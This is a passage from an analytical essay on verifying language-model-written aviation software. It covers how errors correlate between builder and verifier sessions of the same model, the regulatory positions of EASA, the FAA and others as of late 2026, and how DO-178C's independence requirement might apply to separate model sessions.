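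However, an engineer with the authority to approve requirements may not read them carefully, and may approve 300 fluent requirements from an AI without noticing that none mentions a go-around. Sion and April expect a Verification Contract to stay short enough to review properly, because its length depends on the number of requirements and risks, not the amount of code. They also say that researchers still need to study whether presenting evidence this way improves people's release decisions.

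The objection is therefore partly right, because the candidate rule can make a team show where its requirements came from without making anyone think about them. It would help if the owners listed the situations that worry them before reading the AI's draft, for the same reason that a reviewer should work out results before reading a clause.

### Objection: a fresh session may repeat the misreading

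Ghanem gives a formula for this problem, based on older research into the failures of independently written programs. Let b be the chance that the builder introduces a fault when handling a particular requirement, and t the chance that the verifier misses that fault. Both vary from one requirement to another. On average, the chance that a fault gets past both is:

Pr(fault escapes) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

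The covariance is positive when the requirements that are hard for the builder are also hard for the verifier.

Suppose 90 percent of requirements are clear and 10 percent are ambiguous. The builder misreads 1 percent of the clear ones and 40 percent of the ambiguous ones. The verifier misses 10 percent of the faults in the clear ones and 80 percent of those in the ambiguous ones. Averaged over all requirements, these rates are 4.9 percent for the builder and 17 percent for the verifier, so if their errors were independent, a fault would escape in about 0.8 percent of requirements. Instead, one escapes in 3.3 percent, about four times as many, because the builder and the verifier have trouble with the same requirements.

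Ghanem calls this factor of four the coincident-failure ratio. A team can estimate it by comparing how often the verifier misses the builder's own faults with how often it misses faults from an unrelated source. In the example, these rates are 67 and 17 percent.

Two recent preprints that Ghanem cites suggest that different models also fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus collected 48 programs that coding agents had written from one specification, using 23 models. Many failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Variety did help, since taking the majority result of three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that a majority vote of five programs brought less than half the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently.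 Both experiments compared programs with each other, and Ghanem notes that nobody has yet measured the effect directly across models that build, defend and test the same software.

The objection therefore holds for misreadings. A fresh session is worth using because it protects against copying, but a second reading by the same model deserves much less weight than an independent one. Sion and April's experiment can't refute this, because its builder never misread the specification.

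Shared failures seem to cluster around ambiguous sentences, so a team could look for those sentences before anyone writes clauses or code. In Sion and April's study, verifiers working without the program raised at least one open question in 91.1 percent of runs. But none asked whether an administrator may read every document, a question the researchers had used in their sample contract, so people who know the system still have to supply some of the questions.

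### What regulators had published by late 2026

EASA's rulemaking had started with AI that works as part of an aviation system. Its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it covers systems based on supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA plans to extend the framework to generative AI later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

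In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the agency's technical guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. Gear-warning code that a language model wrote in ordinary Ada is a different case, because the finished software contains no AI.

For that case, EASA's work on tools is more relevant. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" separately from rulemaking in the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. The clearest statement is in a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, which proposes that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". Under the proposal, an organisation that relies on a tool's output without such verification should qualify the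 tool to a level that matches the risk.

Under this approach, a team could use an unqualified language model to write airborne code if the team verified the code fully and independently. But the paper is a contribution to an international discussion, not a regulation, and it doesn't define "independently".

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains how the agency intends to develop methods for assuring the safety of AI. Its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers only the agency's own employees and contractors, and had a cancellation date of 23 March 2026. Two searches found no FAA guidance on airborne software written by generative AI, though some may exist. On the related question of aircraft designed with AI, the consultancy JDA Solutions says in *BWB and AI* (2026) that the FAA has no rule or advisory circular. The consultancy expects the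 agency to hold AI-generated designs to the existing safety requirements.

A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee on AI in aviation is planning a standard numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. June 2026 slides from ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, list its planned publication date as the end of 2026. The slides also list a draft ISO standard on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

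The Pentagon's instruction is more specific than any guidance found from the aviation authorities. According to MeriTalk, the instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. AI-written tests must undergo the same or similar review as manually written code. The instruction applies to military software, so it has no force in civil certification.

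### Can two sessions of one model be independent?

DO-178C requires independent verification to be done by a person other than the developer. A language model session isn't a person, so it's unclear from the wording how to treat one session that checks another's work.

One reading counts only the engineers and treats the model as their tool. An engineer who runs both sessions has verified their own work and fails the requirement, but two engineers who each run a session of the same model formally meet it. Ghanem criticises IEEE 1012 for allowing this. Two organisations can meet its requirements for technical, managerial and financial separation, license the same model, and still share its blind spots.

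A stricter reading would treat the verifying session as a verification tool, so the team would have to qualify it or have someone check its output. Qualification looks difficult, since EASA warns in its paper that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data. So a person would probably have to check whether each clause expresses its requirement.

An authority could also consider the purpose of independence and ask for evidence that the two sessions tend to make different mistakes. The coincident-failure ratio would be one way to measure this, but none of the published aviation documents described here mentions it.

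In its answer about DO-330, EUROCAE separated the people who write a tool's verification cases from those who develop the tool. By analogy, this suggests a similar rule for proofs, where the clauses take the place of the verification cases. At Levels A and B, different engineers should therefore be responsible for the clauses and the program, however many sessions each engineer runs.

None of these documents settles whether that would be enough when both engineers use the same model. A company that wants to rely on this arrangement would have to explain it in its plans and get the authority's agreement in advance, as Airbus did for unit proof.
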